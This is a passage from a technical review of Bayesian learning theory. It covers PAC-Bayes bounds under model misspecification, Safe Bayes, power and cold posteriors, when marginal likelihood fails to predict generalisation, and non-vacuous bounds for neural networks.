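because x² averages 5. The best single setting is θ = 0, with a loss of 3.42 nats. As the data accumulate, the posterior narrows around it, though hardly any observations fall near zero. An equal mixture of θ = −2 and θ = 2 reproduces the source exactly, so no prediction can do better. Its predictive loss is 2.05 nats.

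| Distribution over θ | Gibbs loss | Predictive loss |
|---|---|---|
| All probability at 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 4 | 5.42 | 2.22 |

The evidence bound ranks these in the wrong order for anyone who predicts with the average. It bounds the Gibbs loss, which is two nats higher for the mixture because each of its members predicts half the data badly. The bound still holds for the mixture, but it is more than three nats too high.

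### Bounds that reward disagreement

In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) traced the problem to this use of Jensen's inequality. The Gibbs loss is linear in ρ, so a distribution with all its probability on the best single setting always minimises it. Masegosa proved that this distribution also minimises the predictive loss only if no average predicts better than that setting. A correct model satisfies this condition. For a wrong model, the ordinary posterior minimises a bound that can be loose, and moves towards a single setting as the amount of data grows.

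Masegosa's remedy keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion. Let m(x) be the highest probability that any setting gives to x. Expand −ln p around the average probability p_ρ(x). The first-order term averages to zero, and the second derivative of −ln p is 1/p², which is at least 1/m(x)². Therefore

predictive loss ≤ E_ρ L − V(ρ), where V(ρ) = E_x[ Var_ρ p(x | θ) / (2m(x)²) ].

V measures how much the settings disagree about the probability of an observation. To estimate it from training data, Masegosa wrote the variance as an average over pairs of settings drawn independently from ρ, and applied the 2016 theorem to the pairs. With probability at least 1−δ, this gives

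predictive loss ≤ E_ρ L_n − V_n(ρ) + [ KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½Ψ′ ]/(βn),

where V_n is the training-data version of V and Ψ′ plays the same part as Ψ did before. A pair has twice the KL divergence of a single setting, and dividing by 2βn instead of βn leaves the KL term unchanged and halves the other two. In practice Ψ′ is unknown, so the inequality gives no numerical certificate, but a learner can still minimise the rest.

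The reward for disagreement is small. Probabilities between 0 and m(x) have a variance of at most m(x)²/4, so V cannot exceed 1/8 of a nat. In the two-cluster example, the minimum stays at θ = 0, because spreading ρ around that point raises the Gibbs loss by half the variance of ρ and raises V by less than a fifth of that variance. Masegosa also gives a tighter inequality with a larger variance term. In a linear regression example where the model assumed too little noise, the method based on this inequality kept a wide spread in the intercept, and its averaged prediction matched the noisy data much better than the Bayesian one.

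Masegosa tested two ways of minimising the bounds at β = 1. One fits an independent normal distribution to each weight of a neural network, and the other trains a small, equally weighted ensemble of networks. The networks had 20 hidden units and either classified images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 or predicted the lower half of an image from the upper half. Adding the variance term to each method lowered its test log loss, and the tighter version lowered it further. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where none of the normal approximations beat a single trained network.

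The ensembles did best overall. All their members started from the same weights and saw the same batches of data, so without the variance term they would have stayed identical. This isolates the term's effect well, although the networks were very small.

One can also put the predictive loss itself into the objective. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, choose ρ to minimise

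−(1/n)·Σ ln p_ρ(x_i) + KL(ρ‖π)/n,

or the same expression with another score in place of log loss. If the model is correct, the resulting posterior narrows around the true parameters, as the ordinary one does. If it is wrong, the posterior can stay spread out however much data arrive. With two clusters, it would settle on θ = −2 and θ = 2 with equal weight.

This posterior has no explicit density, and a learner can't update it from one new observation alone. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) approximate it by sampling m settings jointly and scoring their averaged prediction. The joint distribution is an ordinary Gibbs posterior on a larger space, so standard samplers work. They bound the loss of the averaged prediction by the best achievable loss plus two errors, one of order 1/m and one that shrinks at best like (ln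 n)/√n.

### Safe Bayes

Grünwald's *The Safe Bayesian* (2012) has nearly the opposite aim, which is to make the posterior concentrate on the best single setting. Masegosa regards this concentration as the cause of poor predictions. Regression experiments show that the two approaches address different failures.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated each observation by tossing a fair coin. If it landed heads, the inputs and the outcome were all zero. If it landed tails, the inputs were random and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise of variance 1/20. The learner averaged over linear models with between 0 and 50 inputs. The only false assumption in these models was that the noise variance was the same for every observation. The model with four inputs contained the true regression function,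 and its best noise variance was 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20.

The ordinary posterior nevertheless put most of its probability on models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error was around three times that of the best setting. It eventually recovered, but much later when models could use up to 100 inputs. When the noise really was constant, the same method and priors worked very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

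The averaged prediction had excellent log loss throughout. In this experiment the free energy, which is its total loss in sequential prediction, can exceed the total loss of the best setting by only about 3 ln n nats in expectation, or ½ ln n for each of that setting's six parameters. The averaged prediction even had a lower total log loss than the best setting until about the hundredth observation. When all inputs are zero, uncertainty about their coefficients does not affect the prediction. A posterior with low noise and many uncertain coefficients can therefore predict narrowly at zero and more widely elsewhere, which imitates the unequal noise that no single setting can express. The improvement in log loss at zero outweighs the increase elsewhere, but the fitted regression function is poor.

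Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, since a lower log loss means a shorter message. It is also a sign that something is wrong. If θ comes from the prior and the data from p(· | θ), the ratio of the evidence to the likelihood of θ has mean 1. By Markov's inequality, the averaged prediction then beats θ by K nats with probability at most e^(−K). At around 90 observations, the lead in the experiment put this bound below e^(−30), or one in ten trillion.

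Safe Bayes chooses β as follows:

1. Fix a list of candidate values, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each value, go through the data in order and form the Gibbs posterior from the observations so far.
3. Record the Gibbs loss of that posterior on the next observation.
4. Keep the β with the lowest total.

Step 3 uses the Gibbs loss because the predictive loss, which would seem more natural to a Bayesian, selects a β close to 1 and doesn't solve the problem. The Gibbs loss equals the predictive loss plus the gap from Jensen's inequality, so it penalises a posterior that predicts well only because its settings differ. No distribution over settings can have a lower expected Gibbs loss than the best single setting, so a low total means most of the probability lies on settings that are good individually.

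In the main experiment, Safe Bayes usually chose a β of about 0.4. It soon identified the four relevant inputs, and needed about twice as many observations as with the correct model, which is as good as one can expect when half the observations are uninformative. With the correct model, it did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior. The standard alternatives, including Schwarz's criterion, Akaike's criterion and cross-validation for choosing the number of inputs, all did badly on the same data.

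The evidence for Safe Bayes comes mostly from experiments like these. Grünwald's 2012 theorem guarantees that the average of the successive posteriors concentrates on the best setting, but only if the ratio of the probabilities that any two settings give to an observation is bounded. Regression with normally distributed noise violates this condition. Grünwald and van Ommen also call their choice of data evil and leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

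In the two-cluster example, Safe Bayes would, on average, leave β at 1. With a very wide prior, the posterior after i observations has variance 1/(βi), which adds 1/(2βi) to the expected Gibbs loss. This added term is smallest at the largest β on the list. The posterior already concentrates on θ = 0, so it doesn't have the problem that Safe Bayes corrects, and the predictive loss stays at 3.42.

### How much β matters for predictions

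In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) explain why changing β often has so little effect. They prove that if the posterior concentrates on one setting, then for large n all values of β in a fixed range give nearly the same averaged prediction, whether or not the model is correct. After 1,000 observations from the two clusters, moving β from 5 to 0.2 lowers the predictive loss by only about 0.01 nats. Matching the posterior variance of 4 in the table would require a β of 1/(4n), or 0.00025, which would leave the data with almost no influence on the posterior. β can matter more in small samples, and the theorem does not apply to Grünwald and van Ommen's posterior before it concentrates.

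β affects how certain the posterior is about the parameters, even when it barely changes the predictions. In the two-cluster example, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n, but the sample mean varies across data sets with standard deviation √5/√n. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the best θ in only about 62% of data sets. Setting β to 0.2 corrects this exactly. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several methods that choose β for this purpose, and notes that when a model has several parameters, a single β generally cannot correct all their intervals.

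Generalisation bounds give another reason for lowering β. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, recall a bound on the excess loss over the best setting that shrinks like 1/n. The bound requires a small enough β, which can stay fixed as n grows. It also requires the variance of the excess loss to be at most proportional to its mean, so a setting that is nearly as good as the best one must also behave much like it.

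### The case for β = 1

The ordinary posterior (β = 1) has the lowest expected log loss when the data come from the model and its prior. Any other β then discards information or counts it more than once. The chain rule also requires β = 1. For other values, the sequential predictions of the Gibbs posterior do not multiply to a single marginal probability for the data, so their total log loss is not a free energy.

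A defender of β = 1 can answer that if the ordinary posterior predicts badly, the statistician should change the model. In the two-cluster example, a model with two unknown means would reach 2.05 nats per observation with an ordinary posterior. After 100 observations its free energy would be roughly 130 nats lower, because the better fit lowers it by 137 nats and the second mean adds only a few. The evidence would therefore be overwhelmingly higher for the better model, but someone would have to propose that model first. In the regression experiments, letting the noise variance depend on the inputs would remove the mistake.

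Grünwald and van Ommen agree that a model that fails badly should often be replaced. But people also use models they know to be wrong, such as word-prediction models that look only at the last few words, because some setting of the model is good enough for the task. In such cases they want a posterior that finds this setting. If only log loss matters, they recommend the ordinary posterior even when the model is wrong, because its total loss is never much higher than the best setting's. Jewson also accepts that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but adds that even very complex models can be wrong.

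### Cold posteriors

In neural networks, the opposite adjustment usually improves predictions. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, one that is sharper than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Researchers who study this effect raise the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. If they raise only the likelihood, then β = 1/T. Many also raise the prior, which multiplies a normal prior's variance by T, so a cold posterior then combines a larger β with a narrower prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning, where agents that learned to play simple games scored higher at lower temperatures.

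One explanation is that the likelihood is wrong. Suppose a dataset contains only images that three annotators independently gave the same label. The probability of three matching labels is the cube of the probability of one, so the correct likelihood for each image is the usual one cubed. A posterior with β = 3 is then the ordinary posterior of a better model, and the cold posterior effect is not evidence against Bayes' theorem. Another possible cause is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that it accounted for most of the effect in their experiments, but Seth Nabarro and colleagues found a year later that the effect can persist even when the model accounts for augmentation properly.

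Others blame the prior or the approximations that make Bayesian networks computable. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared these two explanations without data augmentation. They trained networks on three image collections with seven approximation methods and four families of priors, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The size of the cold posterior effect depended heavily on the approximation method and little on the prior family. The effect was strong for methods that fit an independent normal distribution to each weight, mixed for Laplace approximations, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart.

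*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) gives a plausible explanation for the result with independent normal distributions. It shows that this approximation can make predictions too spread out, which cooling partly corrects. In such cases, we can infer little about the exact posterior from the benefit of a low temperature.

These results do not rule out the prior as a cause, because Cheng and colleagues held the widths of their priors fixed and tried only simple families. Earlier work by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues, using slower sampling methods, found that heavy-tailed priors could reduce the effect. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that the approximation method matters, but no single explanation covers all the experiments. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method first and then tune the temperature on held-out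 data.

The theory for such tuning is incomplete. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lets β depend on the data in any way, and finds that the usual normal approximation for the posterior mean fails when β falls to about 1/√n. It describes how to choose β in practice as an open question.

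## 2022: when higher evidence goes with worse predictions

If the same tail constants cover several models, the 2016 theorem gives the lowest bound on test loss to the model with the highest evidence. Many researchers have also used the evidence to predict which trained model will do best on new data. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues argued that this is unsafe, and gave examples in which models with higher evidence made worse predictions. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

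The evidence is the probability of getting the training data with parameters drawn from the prior. Prediction quality depends instead on the probability that the posterior gives to new data. The last terms in the chain rule's sum resemble predictions of new data, but the first terms count just as much, even though they come from a model that has hardly learned anything.

A vague prior spreads its probability over many parameter settings that the first few observations rule out. The free energy includes the full penalty for this narrowing, even if the resulting posterior predicts very well.

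### A normal mean with three priors

Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the simplest possible model, a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Suppose that 100 observations average exactly 3, that their spread matches the unit variance, and that the true mean is also 3. For a prior N(μ, σ²) on the mean, only two terms of the free energy depend on the prior:

½·ln(σ² + 1/n) + (x̄ − μ)²/(2(σ² + 1/n)),

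where x̄ is the sample average. For the prior N(0, 1) they add up to 4.46 nats, and for the very vague prior N(0, 10⁶) to 6.91. The evidence therefore favours the narrower prior by 2.45 nats, or odds of more than eleven to one. But the narrower prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero, to 300/101, or 2.970, while the vague prior leaves it at 3.000.

Lotfi and colleagues also try a prior with mean 2 and variance 0.07, which is narrow and centered on the wrong value. The table shows all three priors, with losses in nats per observation.

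| Prior | Posterior mean | Free energy per observation | Gibbs loss | Predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 2.970 | 1.487 | 1.4243 | 1.4194 |
| N(2, 0.07) | 2.875 | 1.492 | 1.4311 | 1.4267 |
| N(0, 10⁶) | 3.000 | 1.511 | 1.4239 | 1.4190 |

The vague prior has the lowest evidence and the best predictions. The differences in predictive loss are small, 0.0004 nats between the first and last rows, because 100 observations are plenty to estimate one number. The confident, wrong prior hurts predictions more, but its evidence is almost seven times that of the vague prior.

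The vague prior's disadvantage comes from the first observation. Averaged over samples from this source, its loss there is 4.06 nats higher than that of N(0, 1), because it puts most of its probability on values in the hundreds or thousands. It predicts better than N(0, 1) from the second observation on, and recovers 1.62 nats over the remaining 99. Even with unlimited data, the expected gap in total loss only narrows to 2.41 nats, although the two posteriors make practically identical predictions by then.

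If the true mean were within about 1.4 of zero, the posterior mean under N(0, 1) would have lower expected squared error than the posterior mean under the vague prior.

### Comparing upper limits

These results are consistent with the 2016 theorem, which gives an upper bound on each model's test loss. The gap between the bound and the loss can differ between models. In the table, the free energy per observation exceeds the Gibbs loss by 0.062 nats for N(0, 1) and by 0.087 for N(0, 10⁶). The vague prior has the lower loss, but its larger gap gives it the higher bound. To show that one model predicts better than another, we would need an upper bound for the first that is below a lower bound for the second, and the theorem gives no lower bounds.

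The slack in the full bound is far larger than these figures, too large for the bound to help determine which prior predicts better. With 100 observations, the tail term Ψ is infinite for all three priors, so the theorem gives no finite bound unless the priors are truncated to a finite range. Truncating N(0, 1) to means from −4 to 4 gives a worst-case tail term of 12.4 nats per observation, and truncating N(0, 10⁶) to means from −1,000 to 1,000 gives about 250,000.

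Some researchers nevertheless treat the bound as a reason to maximise the evidence. *Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (2023), for example, lists tighter upper bounds among the advantages of using the evidence to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. The bounds are tighter, but that does not imply a lower test loss.

### Training speed

A learning curve shows how the loss on the next observation changes as a model sees more data, and the free energy is the area under this curve. In 2020 Lyle, Schut and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, used this connection to estimate the evidence of linear models from how fast they train. Lotfi and colleagues object to the broader claim that models which train faster have higher evidence, because it holds only if all the models start from the same loss. The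 model with the vague prior above learns the mean from a single observation, faster than the other two, but has the lowest evidence because its initial loss is so high.

They tested this on curves made of sine and cosine waves. The true curve contained nine frequencies, with random coefficients that shrank as 1/d² for frequency d. They drew 100 points from it with a little noise, and fitted one model with all nine frequencies and another with only the first three. In both models, every coefficient had the prior N(0, 1). The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model.

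The learning curves crossed at about 50 observations. After that, the nine-frequency model predicted better, but its evidence remained lower until there were 297 observations. Anyone who chose a model by its evidence between those two points would have picked the worse predictor.

The prior can explain this result. The Bayesian calculations were exact for both models, so there was no approximation error. The true coefficients at the ninth frequency had a standard deviation of 1/81, so a prior with standard deviation 1 was 81 times too wide. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model priors that matched the true coefficients, its evidence rose to about the same level as the small model's, and it predicted well on both small and large samples. So its evidence had been low because of a bad prior, not because it had too many frequencies. But people usually compare models because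 they don't know which prior is good.

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2021) had put training speed to practical use in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*. They ranked partly trained networks by the sum of their training losses so far, and cited the link between the evidence and PAC-Bayes bounds as part of their motivation. In their tests on several collections of architectures, the early losses were the least useful, and the ranking agreed best with final test accuracy when they summed only the losses from the most recent pass through the data. Because these were ordinary networks, not Bayesian ones, the sum did not estimate the evidence, but the result fits Lotfi and colleagues' diagnosis.

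### Choosing a network

The Laplace approximation is one of the most common ways to estimate the evidence for neural networks. In 2021, Alexander Immer and colleagues proposed using this estimate to choose between trained networks. Lotfi and colleagues repeated this set-up with 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared the ranking by evidence with the ranking by test accuracy.

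The result depended on the prior precision, which is the inverse of each weight's prior variance. At a precision of 100, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate. Lowering the precision to 0.1 and then 0.001 made the correlation increasingly negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The Laplace formula explains the reversal. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior variance 100,000 times larger, which adds about 5.8 nats to the free energy for every weight that the data determine well. Larger networks have more such weights, so their estimated evidence falls most, whatever their accuracy.

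One objection is that the precision should not be fixed arbitrarily. When Lotfi and colleagues chose a separate precision for each layer by maximising the evidence, as Immer and colleagues do, the correlation became positive again. With a single precision for the whole network, the correlation stayed negative among the convolutional networks. David MacKay had seen something similar in the early 1990s and concluded that a poor correlation is a sign that the model is poor and should be improved. Lotfi and colleagues reply that there is no theory for how many prior settings to optimise. Optimising too few leaves the ranking unreliable, and optimising too many leads to overfitting.

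A second experiment used six architectures and varied the training set from 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The estimated evidence correlated positively with test log-likelihood on small training sets and negatively on larger ones.

These experiments can't separate the faults of the evidence from those of the Laplace approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model in which x has mean sin w and w is uniform between −α and α. Widening the range adds peaks that fit equally well, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so doubling α raises the estimated free energy by 0.69 nats. In a network with many equivalent solutions, the error could be large. The exact examples show that the evidence itself can mislead, but we can't tell from them how much of the negative correlation in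 networks this explains.

### Tuning the prior

People also use the evidence to set hyperparameters by searching for the prior that gives the training data the highest probability. This can overfit if the search includes a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution, because that prior would generate the training data almost every time and so has high evidence.

Lotfi and colleagues produced such a case with a Gaussian process, a prior over curves that has a mean function and a rule for how smoothly the curves vary. They drew 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process and trained on the first 50. With a constant mean, the predictions for the other 50 were uncertain but reasonable. They then replaced the constant with a small neural network and tuned its weights by maximising the evidence. The mean curve fit the training points closely, but the predictions beyond them were wrong and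 very confident. The Occam factor did not prevent this because it penalises the narrowing from prior to posterior, and a prior already centred on the fitted curve narrows very little.

Unlike the evidence, the PAC-Bayes bound has a safeguard against this. The bound holds for a prior fixed in advance, and choosing among m priors adds ln m to its numerator. For one hyperparameter with a hundred possible values, this is 4.6 nats. A thousand such hyperparameters add 4,605 nats, or 0.46 nats per observation with 10,000 observations. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a search over continuous values loses the guarantee altogether. Rounding the result to a grid chosen beforehand restores it, but with thousands of hyperparameters the added term is large.

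Maximising the evidence can also make curves too smooth. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4. The length scale is the distance over which the curve changes appreciably. The length scale with the highest evidence was longer than 4 on average, especially with fewer than 20 observations.

### Dropping the early terms

Lotfi and colleagues' partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood. It leaves the first m−1 terms out of the chain rule and keeps the rest:

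ln p(x_m, …, x_n | x_1, …, x_{m−1}) = F_{m−1} − F_n.

This is the evidence for the later observations, using the posterior from the earlier ones as the prior. James Berger and Luis Pericchi used a similar quantity in 1996 to compare models whose priors don't sum to one, and Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes used one in 2020 to reduce the influence of the prior.

In the experiment with waves, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on about 85 of the 100 points and averaged over 200 random orderings. The nine-frequency model now scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model 11.45, which agrees with how well they actually predicted. Among the 25 networks, the conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Correcting the overconfidence improved the correlation.

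Their most practical result concerns deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process and all the network's weights are hyperparameters. When there were few training examples, maximising the conditional score, with 90% of the training data as the earlier part, gave lower test errors than maximising the full evidence, but the gap closed with more data. The conditional score was also better when the test data differed from the training data, for example when a model trained on one collection of handwritten characters had to classify another.

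The conditional score is also easier to estimate. Random draws from the prior of a large network almost never fit the data, so averaging their likelihoods does not give a usable estimate of the evidence. But draws from a posterior based on most of the data usually fit the remaining data reasonably well.

One drawback of the conditional score is that it compares priors on fewer observations. In the normal mean example, with 80 observations in the earlier part and 20 in the later one, the vague prior scores higher than N(0, 1), as it should, but by only 0.009 nats on average. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.15 nats across random orderings, so the better prior scores higher in only about 52% of them. Averaging over many orderings removes this noise but takes more computation.

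The change has a similar effect on the PAC-Bayes bound. The posterior from the first 80 observations is a legitimate prior for the other 20 because it doesn't depend on them. With this prior, the tail term is finite, at about 0.16 nats per observation, because the means the prior allows are all close to 3. But the confidence term ln(1/δ) is divided by 20 instead of 100, so at δ = 0.05 it rises from 0.03 to 0.15 nats. Adding these two terms to the conditional free energy of 1.42 nats per observation gives a bound of about 1.73. This is well above the actual Gibbs loss of 1.42, but the original priors gave no finite bound.

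For neural networks, the conditional score is close to an ordinary validation score. Lotfi and colleagues trained on 80% of the training images, used 5% to rescale the approximate posterior, and measured the averaged predictions on the remaining 15%. They report that the validation loss of the averaged predictions correlated with test accuracy about as well as the conditional score did. The two scores differ in principle, because the conditional score uses the joint probability of the held-out observations, which depends on how the model would learn from one to the next. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the conditional score is a better way to tune many hyperparameters by gradient, but accept that it can still overfit. It also had the same bias towards long length scales.

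Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that dropping the early terms doesn't always solve the problem. Kirsch separates two causes of bad predictions, prior-data conflict and misspecification. In a prior-data conflict, the model can represent the source but its prior favours the wrong settings. More data cure only the first cause. If the model with the better prior is also the more misspecified one, the learning curves cross. A conditional score that starts before the crossing still averages over predictions made from too little data, and can favour the model that will predict worse. Kirsch constructed a simple two-class problem in which both the conditional score and Ru and colleagues' measures of training speed fail this way. The result therefore depends on m, and nobody knows in advance where the curves will cross.

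### What the evidence does well

Lotfi and colleagues accept the evidence as a test of fixed hypotheses. Their example is the orbit of Mercury, which deviated slightly from Newton's predictions. An unseen planet, a ring of debris or a modified law of gravity could each explain the deviation, but each could also have explained many other orbits. General relativity explained the deviation without being able to fit those other orbits, and in 1991 William Jefferys and James Berger calculated that it had much higher evidence than its rivals. The evidence suits this comparison because it measures how probable each theory, as it stood before the data, made the observed orbit. Lotfi and colleagues don't count its sensitivity to the prior as a defect here, since the prior is part of the hypothesis.

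The evidence can also identify constraints, which maximum likelihood never does. If data lie near a plane in a space of many dimensions, a model with more dimensions always fits at least as well, but the evidence can recover the true number of dimensions from the training data alone. People have used it in the same way to learn that rotating an image shouldn't change its label.

Choosing hyperparameters by the evidence has had its biggest practical success with Gaussian processes. Their evidence has an exact formula when the noise is normal, and one can follow its gradient to set many hyperparameters without a validation set. Lotfi and colleagues themselves say that this works much better for Gaussian processes than standard cross-validation. *Improving Hyperparameter Learning under Approximate Inference in Gaussian Process Models* (2023) treats it as the default even for classification,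 where one has to approximate the evidence. On a small data set of radar signals, the evidence and the predictive density on test data varied with the hyperparameters in similar ways. Expectation propagation came closer to a slow but accurate calculation than the Laplace and variational methods did.

Even with Gaussian processes, some recent users check the evidence against held-out predictions or replace it. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends the evidence for comparing candidate models and cross-validation for the final check. *A data-driven prediction for the primordial deuterium abundance* (2026) combines nuclear experiments that mildly disagree. Maximising the evidence could overfit to experiments that reported very small errors, so the analysis chooses the hyperparameters that best predict each experiment from the others. *Uncertainty Quantification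 for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (Skorna, Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the energies of molecules from simulations, and uses a leave-one-out score in place of the likelihood for a similar reason.

### Replies and later tests

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) sets the 2016 theorem against Lotfi and colleagues' argument. It says that a model chosen for high evidence comes with a guarantee of good performance on new data, and that the debate is "far from concluded". However, the theorem guarantees only an upper limit on test loss. A low enough limit ensures good predictions, even if another model would predict better, but the limits were too loose to ensure this in the examples where higher evidence went with worse predictions.

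Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, accepts that maximising the evidence is the same as minimising the bound under the theorem's assumptions, but warns against comparing different kinds of model by their complexity. A KL divergence between distributions over network weights is not on the same scale as one between distributions over Gaussian-process curves. The free energies are still comparable, because each is minus the log probability of the same data, but each depends on the choice of prior.

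The evidence does better when comparing data sets. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile many measures of generalisation are, contrasts them with an evidence-based PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis published in 2020. That bound rises when more training labels are wrong, and correctly orders three image data sets from easiest to hardest. Many other measures change with the optimiser or the batch size even when the test error doesn't. This supports using the evidence to judge how hard a data set is for a given prior, but doesn't show that it can rank architectures on one data set.

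*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* avoids the problem of the vague prior by choosing the prior width that minimizes the approximate free energy. One part of the resulting score measures the size of the fitted weights, and the other measures how sensitive the fit is to small changes. In experiments with polynomials and random wave features, these parts helped tell good interpolating models from weaker ones. Tuning a single width leaves little room for overfitting, but the experiments cover only linear models.

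In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025), Harvey, Petrov and Hughes report a failure that comes from approximating the evidence. They trained a network with more than a million weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the evidence lower bound to set both the hyperparameters and the posterior, a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight. The solution with the better bound classified only 28.6% of test images correctly, while one with a worse bound reached 87.3%. With so many weights and so few images, the KL term outweighed the training loss and kept the posterior close to the prior.

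Harvey and colleagues obtained the better solution by multiplying the training loss by the ratio of weights to observations, a β of more than 1,000. Across image and text classifiers, this matched the accuracy of a grid search and cut the time from over 88 hours to under three. In a regression model with 1,024 features, for which they could compute the exact evidence, the hyperparameters with the highest evidence fitted the data well when combined with the exact posterior, and the restricted posterior caused the underfitting.

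## 2017–2026: evidence bounds for neural networks

Neural networks were a hard case for learning theory because they can fit almost any data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly. The same architectures predict well when trained on correct labels. A bound that depends only on which functions a network can represent has the same value in both cases. For random yes-or-no labels the test error is 50%, so such a bound cannot fall below 50%, however learnable the real data are.

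The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a modern network usually exceeds the number of training examples, which makes bounds based on it vacuous. It also grows with the number of parameters, whereas the test error of large networks tends to stay level or fall as they get larger. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) reviewed the alternatives in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* and knew of no margin bound that was not vacuous. Margin bounds combine the size of the weights with the confidence of the predictions, and some of them rise as the training set grows, while the measured error falls.

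PAC-Bayes bounds can avoid the problem because the KL divergence depends on the labels as well as the architecture. A network that memorises random labels must move further from its prior than one that finds a pattern.

### The first informative numbers

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they added Gaussian noise to the trained weights and adjusted the centre and width of the noise for each weight to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights.

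For a network with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or 0.094 per image. With noise in its weights, the network had a training error of 2.8%, so the Langford–Seeger formula gives an upper bound of about 16% on its test error. The measured test error was 3.4%. Larger networks had bounds of up to 22%, and with random labels the bound exceeded 100%. These figures apply to the networks with noisy weights, not to the networks originally produced by training.

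### The probability of fitting every label

Valle-Pérez and Louis started from a different quantity. Take the distribution of random initial weights as the prior, and let P(S) be the probability that a network drawn from it labels all n training examples correctly, before any training. This is the prior mass of the surviving rules in McAllester's 1998 theorem, so −ln P(S) is a free energy. For two classes, and data that some network can label without error, they proved that

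−ln(1−error) < [ −ln P(S) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n−1).

With probability at least 1−δ over the training data, the inequality holds with probability at least 1−γ for a network drawn from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to networks with no training errors. The theorem therefore bounds the error of a single sampled network, whereas the older bound covered only the average error of rules with no training errors.

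Adding a step to the argument for the surviving rules proves a slightly stronger version. By that argument, with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior average of (1−L)⁻ⁿ is at most 1/(δ·P(S)). Markov's inequality, applied this time to the draw from the posterior, then implies that a single network has (1−L)⁻ⁿ of at most 1/(γ·δ·P(S)) with probability at least 1−γ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the theorem without the ln n, and with n in place of n−1. The ln n and the n−1 appear in Valle-Pérez and Louis's version because they used a more general lemma of McAllester's.

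Suppose n = 10,000, −ln P(S) = 1,000 nats and δ = γ = 0.01. The numerator is 1,018.4 and the right-hand side is 0.1019, so the error is below 9.7%. The version without the extras gives 9.6%.

In the example, random networks produce the true labelling with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The 10,000 images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so if all were equally likely, each would have probability e⁻⁶⁹³¹ and the limit on test error would be 50.1%, which is about right for labels that nobody can predict. The true labelling is e⁵⁹³¹ times as likely as that. The logarithm on the left keeps the limit below 100% in every case, so falling below 50% is a better test of whether it is informative.

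### Functions and parameters

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a bound can become much looser if its posterior favours some of these settings over others. Let ρ and π be distributions over weights, and let ρ̄ and π̄ be the distributions over functions that they produce. Then

KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ̄‖π̄) + E_f KL( ρ(·|f) ‖ π(·|f) ),

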